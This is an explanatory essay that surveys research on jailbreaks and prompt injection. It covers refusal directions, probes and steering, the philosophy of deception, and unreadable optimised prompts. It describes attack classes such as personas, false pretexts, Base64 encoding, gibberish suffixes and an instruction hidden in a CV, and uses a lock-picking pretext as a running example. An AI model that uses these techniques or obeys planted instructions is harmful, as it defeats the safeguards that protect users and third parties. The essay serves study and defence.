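# Whether Language Models Represent the Meaning and Harmfulness of Adversarial Prompts

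## Adversarial prompts, refusal and hidden states

An adversarial prompt is an input, written by a person or found by automated search, that is meant to make a language model act against its training or instructions. The most familiar kind is the jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People often say that such prompts "trick" or "deceive" the model, which implies that the model failed to understand what the prompt asked. Whether it failed is partly an empirical question, because researchers can record the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer, change them, and observe how the output changes.

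### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Researchers call the result a base model. It continues text but does not consistently refuse requests.

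Chat models learn to refuse in later training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe these models as trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety. For safety, developers typically finetune the model (train it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples) using judgements from humans or another AI system about which answers are better. This makes the model more likely to decline certain categories of request. Refusal in this sense is visible in the output, and researchers often detect it rather crudely. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, count a response as a refusal if it contains one of a set of stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

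Before a user's message reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the answer should begin. The closing tokens affect refusal even though they are the same for every request. When Zhao and colleagues gave three open models harmful requests without the tokens that normally follow the user's text, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Some of the refusal behaviour seems to depend on the template, which is one reason why studies of model internals look so closely at the last few tokens before the answer.

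### Types of adversarial prompt

Any list of types is somewhat arbitrary, and real attacks mix them. Five come up again and again in work on what models represent:

- Unreadable prompts look like gibberish to people but reliably affect a model. An optimisation program finds them, scoring candidate strings by how likely they make a compliant answer.
- Persona prompts ask the model to play a character to whom the usual rules supposedly do not apply.
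- Persuasion and false pretexts leave the request in plain language but surround it with an argument, or with an innocent-sounding reason for asking.
- Disguised or encoded requests keep the content and change the form, for instance by putting it into a cipher, a rarely used language or computer code.
- Planted instructions sit in a document, web page or tool result that the model processes while working for someone else. This is prompt injection.

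David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it.

The two main categories differ in who the attacker is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the primary user. In the CV case, the user is the victim. Usage varies somewhat, since NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the offending instructions. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of the attack literature, reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through outside data. It found jailbreaking in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, which gives some idea of where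 research effort has gone.

### The two failure modes of 2023

Wei and colleagues gave an early account of why jailbreaks work, and NIST still uses their two categories to classify manually written jailbreaks. Wei's team tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety testing, and labelled each output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

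They called one failure mode competing objectives. Training makes the model likely to follow harmless-looking instructions and to continue a text the way it began, and a prompt can use either tendency to counteract refusal. The evidence comes from controlled variations of prompts. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests when prompts set restrictive rules for the wording of the answer, and with none when the rules were inverted. So the content of the rules mattered, not just the oddness of including a list of rules.

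Mismatched generalization, the other failure mode, arises because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn an ability without being trained to refuse harmful requests that use it. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as plain characters. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of requests encoded in Base64 and refused the other 66%, but it answered only 3% of the same requests in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer in this case. It answered 3% of the encoded requests and produced something unclear for 91%, apparently because it could not decode them.

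These rates are not a reliable guide to current systems, which are several generations newer. But the same classes of attack still work. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasion, obfuscation and automatically found suffixes among the methods that get past safety training on frontier models.

The larger limitation is that GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary, so Wei and colleagues could see which prompts worked but not the models' internal computation. They called their confirmation "indirect". The Base64 result, for example, could have arisen in either of two ways. GPT-4 may have decoded the request without representing its content as harmful. Or it may have represented the content as harmful but not refused, because training had tied refusal to ordinary-looking text. Mismatched generalization is equally consistent with both explanations.

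### Three questions inside "tricked"

Calling a model "tricked" runs together questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the model register what the input says?
2. Does it register that the request is harmful?
3. Does it act on that, by refusing?

Here, saying that a model "registers" information means only that its internal state carries the information in a form that later computation could use, and implies nothing about awareness.

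GPT-3.5 Turbo may not represent the content of a prompt encoded in Base64. A model might instead understand a harmful request but compute nothing that distinguishes it from a harmless one, such as a request for a recipe. Or it might compute that distinction and comply anyway, in which case something has gone wrong, but "tricked" seems like the wrong word for it.

A model that fails to recognize the harm in a prompt can give the same answer as one that recognizes it and complies anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, notes that its refusal rates therefore cannot show whether an encoding has damaged the model's representation of harm or only disrupted the use of an intact one. The distinction matters in practice because a damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while an unused one calls for fixing the step from representation to refusal.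 The study tried to settle the question with a measurement inside the model, but found that the measurement did not meet the study's own standard and withdrew it.

Planted instructions fit the scheme less well. A line asking for a CV to be approved is not harmful on its face. It is an attack because the applicant wrote it rather than the recruiter, so a model needs to register the source. David C argues that models make no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and that they only ever predict the next token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) complicates this a little. Its measurements suggest that models do represent who is speaking, but rely on the text's style over the chat template's role markers when the two conflict, so they can represent planted text as coming from the role it imitates.

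### Hidden states and directions

To get past behaviour, researchers work with hidden states. A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller open models that most of this research uses. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that typically runs to thousands of entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal computations, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

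$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention term has been added and the formula leaves out some rescaling. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's state separately. Because every layer adds to a running total, information that an early layer writes can persist to the end.

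Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hidden state can reflect the whole request only from the request's last token onward. Research therefore focuses mostly on two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template, just before the model answers.

A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the working assumption is that some properties of the input vary along a line in that space, which researchers call a direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with decent support for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others. The usual way to find a candidate direction is the difference of means. Fix a layer and a token position, run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the hidden states in each set, and subtract:

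$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless}).$$

Chua and colleagues, for example, use 300 prompts of each kind and then rescale $v$ to length 1.

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, and each set had two prompts. If the harmful prompts' states average (5, 4) and the harmless prompts' states average (1, 1), the difference is $v = (4, 3)$. Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6). Projecting a state $(x, y)$ onto this direction gives $0.8x + 0.6y$, a single score for how far along the direction the state lies.

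| Prompt | Hidden state | Score along $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Harmful B | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| Harmless A | (0, 2) | 1.2 |
| Harmless B | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| New prompt | (4, 2) | 4.4 |

The two group means score 6.4 and 1.4, with a midpoint of 3.9, so the new prompt at (4, 2), which scores 4.4, falls slightly on the harmful side. Another prompt with hidden state (1, 6) also scores 4.4, even though it is far from (4, 2). Projection discards all differences that do not lie along the line, and in a real model those differences span thousands of dimensions.

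The arithmetic also does not establish what $v$ represents. Chua and colleagues recount that researchers obtained both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction from the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, taking the first at the last token of the instruction and the second at the last token of the template. But a safety-trained model refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests and accepts nearly all plainly harmless ones, so in such data the labels "harmful" and "refused" apply to almost the same prompts. Determining which property a direction tracks requires cases where the labels differ, such as successful jailbreaks and needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues argue from such cases that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

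### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test what information those states carry. The common linear version computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. If $w$ were the unit direction above and $b$ were −3.9, the new prompt would get $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62, which means it is probably harmful. If a probe does well on prompts it was not trained on, the hidden states carry the information needed to predict the labels, but the model may not use it.

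Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied what the later stages of training change by comparing 18 base models with their chat versions. They trained probes on the updates that attention and MLP modules add at each layer. The probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and the chat versions showed no systematic improvement. But in all 18 pairs, the later training increased the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in how much MLP updates favoured refusal words over compliance words. The median share of this difference that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% in the base models to 64% in the chat versions.

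If this is right, the recognition of harm, or something that correlates with it, mostly exists before safety training, which mainly builds the response. There are two reasons for caution. First, the later training also taught the chat models to follow instructions, so the changes can't all be attributed to safety training. Second, the main comparison gave base and chat models differently formatted input. When Weng and colleagues gave six of the pairs identical input, the increase in strength remained, but its location in the network varied more.

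Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output, which a probe cannot do. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and see whether the output changes. In the toy example, adding $v$ once to the harmless average (1, 1) gives (5, 4), the harmful average. If a real model then starts refusing harmless requests, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more than that. The added vector may disturb several properties at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Success also does not show that the direction is the only place where the model represents the property.

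## What it would mean for a model to be deceived

We need to know what deception requires before probes and steering can help decide whether a prompt deceived a model. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, which is that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers developed this definition mostly with people in mind, but several of the details they argue about also matter for language models.

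### From the definition to three conditions

A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but an attacker who invents a story has not deceived a model unless the model comes to believe something false. Lying, on the traditional definition, also requires the speaker to address something that the speaker takes to be a person, and Mahon lists robots, goldfish and dogs as things that fail this test. Deception requires only a victim capable of having beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. An attacker might therefore be able to deceive a model without being able to lie to it, provided that the model has beliefs or something close enough to them.

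People can deceive without making a false statement, for example with a question, a command or a true but misleading remark. This matters because adversarial prompts consist largely of instructions, which are neither true nor false.

Many philosophers add that the false belief has to come from evidence the deceiver supplies. In Mahon's example, Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew has deceived Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove this and Ben reads it and believes it, but not if he causes the belief by operating on Ben's brain or drugging him.

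The definition also requires an intention to cause the false belief, and attackers often have no such intention. Someone who runs a search program to find an unreadable prompt wants the model to comply and may not care what it represents along the way. But the attacker's intention has little bearing on whether the model grasped its input. Leaving it aside, three conditions remain:

1. The model has internal states that can be false.
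2. The prompt makes one of those states false, or keeps it false.
3. The false state explains why the model did what it did.

The requirement about explanation comes from the phrase "tricked into" rather than from the definition, since a person can be deceived without acting on the false belief. A guard who lets everyone through out of habit may still believe that a forged pass is genuine. The visitor has deceived the guard, but the forgery doesn't explain why the guard let the visitor in.

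Steering gives a rough test of whether a false state explains an answer. In the two-number toy example, the harmful prompts averaged 6.4 and the harmless ones 1.4. Suppose a harmful request scores 6.4 in plain words, and a pretext lowers the score to 1.6 and gets the model to comply. Adding 4.8 times the unit direction restores the score to 6.4 without changing the prompt. If the model now refuses, the low score probably helped cause the compliance. If it still complies, the model may have been wrong about the harm, but that error doesn't explain the answer.

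However, a low harm score may reflect ignorance rather than a mistake. Mahon distinguishes a person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia from one who thinks it is Riga. Only the second person is mistaken, and it is controversial whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them. Projection onto a direction gives a number for any input, including text the model cannot decode, so a score of 1.6 might mean that the model has classed the request as harmless or that it has computed nothing about harm. If other probes can recover what the request is about and the harm score is still low, a mistake becomes more likely than ignorance.

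### Five descriptions of a successful attack

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse to help users get into other people's homes. A user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's flat, falsely claiming to live there and to have lost the key. The model explains how. It may have been deceived, but there are at least four competing descriptions of what happened.

| Description | What the model grasped | Internal evidence that would favour it |
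|---|---|---|
| Deceived | The request, but with an error about its harm or about a fact on which the harm depends | The state for that property has the wrong value, and correcting it restores refusal |
| Persuaded | The request, and an argument for complying with it | States that reflect the argument's content, beyond its length and tone, affect the answer |
| Overridden | The request and its harm | The harm signal is as strong as for a plain version, but the signal that normally precedes refusal is weak |
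| Not comprehending | Little or nothing of the request | Probes recover neither the topic nor the harm |
| Playing a role | The request and the fiction around it, and perhaps the harm | Hidden states distinguish the character's answers from the usual assistant's, and changing that part restores refusal |

These descriptions overlap. Persuasion by a false premise is also deception if the model ends up with a false state, while persuasion by true premises and good reasoning is not. Saying that a model was persuaded also claims more than saying it was deceived, because it implies that the model responded to the reasoning. Researchers could test this by scrambling the steps of the argument while keeping its vocabulary and tone. If the model complies just as often, it was probably responding to something else in the text.

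The word "tricked" fits the "overridden" case least well, because the model identified the harm correctly. The competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described could produce this case without any error about the request. On a weaker reading, however, the harm signal is present but nothing later in the network responds to it. "Overridden while recognising the harm" would then be too generous, because recognition seems to require that the signal have some effect on what the model computes.

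A model playing a role is like an actor, who can speak a deceived character's lines without being deceived. Murray Shanahan notes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that one can use human terms for a model fairly safely if one frames its behaviour as role play, a suggestion from his earlier work with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. On this framing, "the assistant believed the user's story" describes the character, as "Othello believed Iago" does, and leaves open what state the underlying network was in. If the refusing assistant is itself a character, a persona prompt replaces one character with another, and neither need be wrong about anything.

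### Which description fits which prompt

False pretexts are the best candidates for deception. The user in the lock example knows that the story is false, offers it as evidence and wants the model to process it as true, so the user meets the attacker's part of the definition, even with the evidence condition included. Any mistake the model makes is about who lives in the flat. The model could correctly represent burglary as harmful and still answer, just as a competent locksmith might believe the same story.

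One behavioural test of whether the model treats the story as evidence is to add an earlier message in which the user says they have never been inside the flat. If the model represents who lives there, that representation should change, and so should its answer. If the answer stays the same, the pretext may have worked only because familiar sentences of that kind tend to come before helpful replies, and "deceived" is too strong a word.

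Unreadable prompts resemble the drug in Andrew's case more than the book. A string of apparent gibberish gives no evidence that a request is harmless, at least none that a person can see. But the analogy isn't exact, because reading and surgery change Ben's brain by different routes, while evidence and interference can both reach a model as tokens. Steering is the closer equivalent of surgery. An unreadable prompt would count as evidence if the model computed some content from it and that content changed how the model represented the request. If the string merely disrupts the step from recognizing harm to refusing, the model was overridden. The model might not comprehend the string itself, but when an attacker attaches it to a request in plain language, the model may still comprehend the request.

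A persona prompt can work without the model representing anything falsely. The model can represent the request as harmful, represent the character as someone who would answer, and continue the text accordingly. Deception is possible only if the fictional frame also lowers the harm signal, and whether the low signal is an error depends on the answer. A villain's vague boast in a story may be harmless, but working instructions are just as usable when a character gives them.

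A model given an encoded request may fail to understand it, which is different from holding a false belief about it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's unclear answers to Base64 requests in *Jailbroken* most obviously suggest that it didn't understand them. GPT-4's answers were on topic, so it understood at least part of the requests in those runs, but it could still have been either "deceived" or "overridden".

Planted instructions can involve a mistake about the source of the text. In the CV example, the model's mistake would be to attribute the applicant's hidden line to the recruiter. If models represent who is speaking but infer it largely from style, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* suggests, the hidden line can cause this mistake. If David C is right that models make no distinction between instructions and data, the model has no representation of the source that could be false, so it isn't deceived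 about the source. Either way, the applicant may have deceived the recruiter. A recruiter who reads the inflated score and believes that the applicant earned it has a false belief in the ordinary sense, and Mahon allows that a person can lie to someone through an intermediary that is not a person, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine.

### When a hidden state can be wrong

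All of this assumes that hidden states can be false, which many physical states can't be. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together by natural law, without any mind or representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information in this sense, which is always true, from representation, which can be false. A rock in the sun carries information about the temperature, as a thermometer does, but the rock can't be wrong about it. On one natural view, a thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so one next to a radiator can be wrong about the temperature of the room.

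Probes measure information. The standard quantity is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Y$. Let $X$ be whether a prompt is harmful and $Y$ the output of a probe. If half the prompts are harmful and the probe labels 90% of each kind correctly, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, about 0.47 bits remain, and so $I(X;Y)$ is about 0.53 bits. This would be just as true if the rest of the network ignored the hidden state entirely. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* therefore also requires what it calls content-sensitive use, meaning that later operations respond to what the state is about.

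Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, turned similar ideas into criteria for language models, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) summarise in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information in the right way to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. In the lock example, the pattern would have to differ between conversations with residents and non-residents. The model would have to use that difference to decide whether to help, and a non-resident's prompt would have to be able to produce the resident pattern.

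A non-resident's false story may not be enough to satisfy this condition, because the pattern might stand for "the user says they live there" rather than "the user lives there". If so, the pattern is correct even when the user lies, and the model has made no mistake. It has been built or trained to help anyone who makes the claim. The same problem affects harmfulness. A state that seems to stand for harm may instead stand for wording that usually accompanies harm, in which case a politely worded harmful request produces a low score that is accurate about the wording.

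How the state responds to other evidence can help settle what it represents. If a pattern rises when the user claims to live in the flat, rises when a pasted tenancy agreement names them, and falls when the landlord's email contradicts the claim, then "the user lives there" describes its content better than "the user claims to live there". No single experiment will fully determine the content, and people who study animal minds face much the same difficulty, but experiments can rule out simpler interpretations one at a time.

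Researchers disagree about whether a definition of representation should require the possibility of error. Harding requires it because representation is supposed to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own, so misrepresentation is not needed to diagnose whether a state represents. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the requirement redundant because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value to a claim. Both objections concern how to identify a representation. Whichever view is right, an attack deceives a model only if the model actually misrepresents something during that attack.

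### Whether a model has beliefs

A state that misrepresents something is not necessarily a belief. Deception, as traditionally defined, requires a false belief, and some writers think that language models cannot have beliefs.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they understood as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. On this view, the model in the lock example has learned how phrases like "my flat" pattern with other phrases. It has no state about any flat that could be false, and the user got the output by supplying the right form. Herrmann and Levinstein mention two replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models' words can refer, on the externalist grounds that, roughly, words get their reference partly from facts outside the speaker's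 head. Piantadosi and Hill instead emphasise the roles that internal states play in relation to each other. Both replies weaken the case for ruling out in advance that a model has a belief about the user, though neither shows that a given model has one.

Shanahan's scepticism is more limited. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) discusses the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. People take this stance when they say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Shanahan considers that harmless, because nobody then asks the watch to get it right next time. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it fundamentally predicts sequences, but he doesn't rule out ascribing beliefs to a system based on one. On this view, the model that received the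 lock request computed a likely continuation of a conversation in which a resident asks for help.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument rests on a confusion between what a system was trained to do and how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Representing what is true could similarly help a model predict text. The reply seems right, but it shows only that models could represent truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to finding that models have no belief-like representations at all.

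Dennett went further than using belief as shorthand. He held that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs to it is a believer, whatever its insides are like. The stance works well for predicting the response to the lock request. Someone who supposes that the model believes the user lives there will predict that it helps, refers to "your flat", and stops helping if the user admits to living elsewhere. The stance works badly for some other attacks. Attributing beliefs to the model gives no reason to expect that a particular string of gibberish will produce compliance, or that a request will become acceptable when written in Base64. So by Dennett's standard, "deceived" is a better description for some types of prompt than for others, and for unreadable prompts an account of the mechanism is more useful.

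*AI and World Models* (2026) objects to the stance itself, arguing that a language model contains no beliefs, feelings or intelligence, and that people's instinct to assume otherwise is a major problem in applying AI. That instinct may well be misleading, but it isn't evidence about the network either way, because people would tend to attribute beliefs to a fluent machine whether or not it had any.

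Herrmann and Levinstein's own proposal sets four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The standards concern truth in general, meaning whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false in a way that helps determine its output. For the lock request, the question is whether the model marks "the user lives in this flat" in this way.

Accuracy requires the marking to be mostly right in cases where the model should know the answer. A state that was wrong about everything would hardly count as being about residence, so a deceived model's error has to be an exception among many correct cases. But accuracy alone is weak evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers built to read a model's beliefs from statements such as "Penguins can fly". Once the data included negated statements, accuracy on a set of common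 facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had evidently detected something that coincided with truth in the original data.

Coherence concerns how statements relate to each other. The marking should be about the same for "I live in this flat" and "this flat is my home", opposite for "I don't live in this flat", and defined for combinations such as "I live in this flat and I have lost my key". A pattern that changes sharply when a statement is rephrased is unlikely to be a belief. For similar reasons, an attack that works only in one exact wording is unlikely to involve deception.

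Uniformity requires that a method for reading the truth marking in sentences about flats also work for sentences about medicine or geography. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement and report weak evidence that models don't meet it. Marks and Tegmark, whose experiments they discuss, found cases in which the direction for truth differed even between closely related kinds of statement, such as affirmative and negative sentences about cities. A model without a common direction for truth could still keep track of who lives in the flat, but researchers couldn't detect this with a probe trained on sentences about cities.

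The use standard requires the marking to function as a belief in producing the output. To test this, one would change the marking for "the user lives here" from true to false, leave the text alone, and see whether the model stops helping. The result would be harder to interpret than it is for a grammatical property. Changing the state for "People" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are", but the effect of changing a belief depends on everything else the system is doing. For example, a model that tries to inform its user and one that tries to mislead them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently.

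Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, because people control a model's training data and prompts and could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs. They rejected the idea because reasonableness is too hard to test and less useful for explaining success. It is still useful for analyzing the lock request. A model that represents the user as a resident is wrong but not obviously unreasonable if it has only the user's word. The mistake is worse if the model has also read the landlord's email contradicting the user. The model was deceived in both cases if the user's story caused the false representation, but only the second case suggests that it failed to process what was in the prompt.

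Attributing belief to a model in this fairly demanding sense therefore takes much more evidence than a reading of one direction on one set of prompts. Many of the practical questions don't require it. Researchers can remain undecided about belief and still investigate whether an attack lowers a model's harm signal or leaves it intact. If they found that the signal was wrong, "misrepresentation" would be the safer word.

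### Machines in the law of fraud

English courts and legislators considered whether a machine can be deceived long before chatbots existed. *Davies v Flackett* (1973) is an authority for the view that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, although with a reservation about whether this holds under the Theft Acts. Under that view, a person who obtained a service by giving false details to a machine might have committed no offence, though a person who obtained goods that way had usually committed theft. The Fraud Act 2006 closed this gap by shifting the focus from the victim's belief to the defendant's conduct. Under section 2(5), a person can make a false representation to a machine that handles communications, even if no human is involved. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine, and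 add that when someone misuses a credit card in a shop, it is immaterial whether the merchant is deceived.

Germany had dealt with the problem twenty years earlier. Section 263a of the Criminal Code, on computer fraud, dates from a law of 15 May 1986 that the legal scholar Karsten Altenhain treats as the beginning of German computer crime law. *Computerbetrug, § 263a StGB* (Heinrich, 2024) explains that the offence keeps all the elements of ordinary fraud except deception and error, because only people can err. Instead, the offender must influence the result of a data processing operation, for instance by using incorrect data. Neither country's provision requires a court to decide what the machine took to be true. Deception still matters in the German offence, however, because on the prevailing view that Heinrich reports, unauthorised use of data counts only if it has the character of a deception.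 Merely acting against the presumed wishes of the machine's operator is not enough.

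## Tests of whether models understand unreadable prompts

Comprehension is most in doubt for unreadable prompts, because people find no meaning in them. Yet these prompts affect models reliably, so either the models respond to something other than meaning, or the prompts have a meaning that people miss. The research seems to support both explanations. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) found gibberish that makes a model output a chosen text but usually stops working after a tiny change. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found gibberish that models can answer questions about. In both studies, a program generated the gibberish by trying many small changes to a string and keeping those that made a particular text more likely.

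### Strings selected for their output

Cherepanova and Zou used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna, which are now old models. They collected 800 target texts, 200 from each of four datasets: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and toxic strings from AdvBench. For each target they searched for a 20-token prompt that would make the model produce it. An attempt succeeded only if the output contained the target word for word.

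For LLaMA2-7B, the search succeeded with 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines, 20% of the emails and 55% of the toxic strings. Vicuna-7B was easier to manipulate, with 66% on Wikipedia and 81% on toxic strings. Cherepanova and Zou take the high rates for toxic text as a sign that safety training doesn't extend to inputs unlike ordinary language. Predictability could also explain part of the difference, because the toxic strings and Wikipedia sentences were the targets whose wording was most predictable to the models, and the search succeeded with fewer than 3% of random token strings. The gibberish was also the entire prompt, so there was no readable request for the model to refuse.

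One comparison suggests that these strings don't work as garbled requests. Cherepanova and Zou measured how likely each target text was after the gibberish and after a plain instruction to repeat the text. For LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia sentences, the typical token probability was about 55% after the gibberish and 15% after the instruction (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.60 and 1.9 per token). A garbled request shouldn't work better than the request itself. But Vicuna-7B showed the opposite pattern on three of the four datasets, so the argument holds for LLaMA2 at best.

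The strings were also fragile. Cherepanova and Zou report in their summary that the success rate was below 20% after a single token was removed, and in their more detailed account that removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of the working prompts. Removing the punctuation broke 97%.

But the strings were not arbitrary. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens came from the target text, although prompts that shared more tokens with the target did not succeed more often. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets. When Cherepanova and Zou plotted LLaMA2-7B's final hidden states at the last token of each prompt, the gibberish, random strings and plain instructions to produce the same texts formed separate clusters. The gibberish's separation from plain instructions is more interesting than its separation from random strings,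 which is unsurprising because that hidden state determines the next token and models typically respond to a random string with a statement that it makes no sense.

### Strings selected for equivalence to a sentence

Duan and colleagues started from a natural sentence $S$ and looked for an unreadable string from which models could recover it. They defined the best string as

$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t),$$

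where $M$ ranges over the models in the search and $t$ over tasks such as translating $x$ into natural language. The resulting strings contain many of the original words, out of order and mixed with code fragments, punctuation and pieces of other languages.

The searches used only Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Duan and colleagues then gave five other models the strings, along with questions about them in plain English. One test, SynContextQA, used 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other, SimGSM8K, used 100 fairly easy school maths problems. As a control, they gave the models the original words in shuffled order with special characters added. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

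| Model | SynContextQA, natural | Shuffled | Unreadable | SimGSM8K, natural | Shuffled | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

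On average these models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on SynContextQA and 61.6% on SimGSM8K.

The shuffled versions matter because a model might answer by spotting keywords. This often works on SynContextQA. If the question asks which company launched a packaging initiative, the model only has to find the company's name, and the shuffled text was enough to answer 54% of the questions. Keyword spotting works less well on the maths problems, where a model has to work out which number belongs to which object. Accuracy on these was 27% with the shuffled text and 54% with the searched strings, even though the shuffled text contained all the original words. The search must have added or restored some information about how the words relate to each other.

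Duan and colleagues ran another control on the maths problems, keeping only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model. Accuracy on these shortened problems was 12% to 24% for the Llama and Mistral models and 25% for Gemma, compared with 41% to 75% across the four models for the searched strings. This control is weaker because it can delete information that the answer depends on. In their printed example, the shortened problem is missing one of the numbers needed for the sum.

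The unreadable strings were only approximately equivalent to the originals. Translating them back into ordinary language reproduced the original exactly for 56% of the SynContextQA strings and 66% of the maths strings. Comprehension also seemed to depend on the question. The hidden states for the unreadable and natural versions became more similar as the model processed the question, and Duan and colleagues infer that models use the question to work out how the keywords fit together. Some of that convergence may have occurred because both inputs then ended in the same words.

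They also tested whether models could learn from such strings. They finetuned three base models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and good answers, with only the instructions replaced by unreadable versions. In a standard comparison of chat responses, these models won 49.71% of the time on average against the same base models finetuned on readable instructions, where 50% would mean equal quality.

A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, which weakens this evidence that the strings carry the meaning of the instructions. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on either readable or unreadable instructions, and 0.582 after training with the instructions left blank. The instructions made more difference to Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.760 with readable instructions, 0.748 with unreadable ones and 0.631 with blanks.

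Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings are not fully unnatural. Performance was much worse when they excluded the original words from the search, so the strings seem to convey meaning more through remnants of the original wording than through an unrelated code.

### Why the two results are compatible

Both searches reward a string for making some text likely. Cherepanova and Zou's search maximises $P_M(T \mid x)$, where $T$ is the target output, so any string that triggers $T$ satisfies the objective, whether or not it describes $T$. In Duan and colleagues' search, the task $t$ is already an instruction to translate, so the string only has to supply the content.

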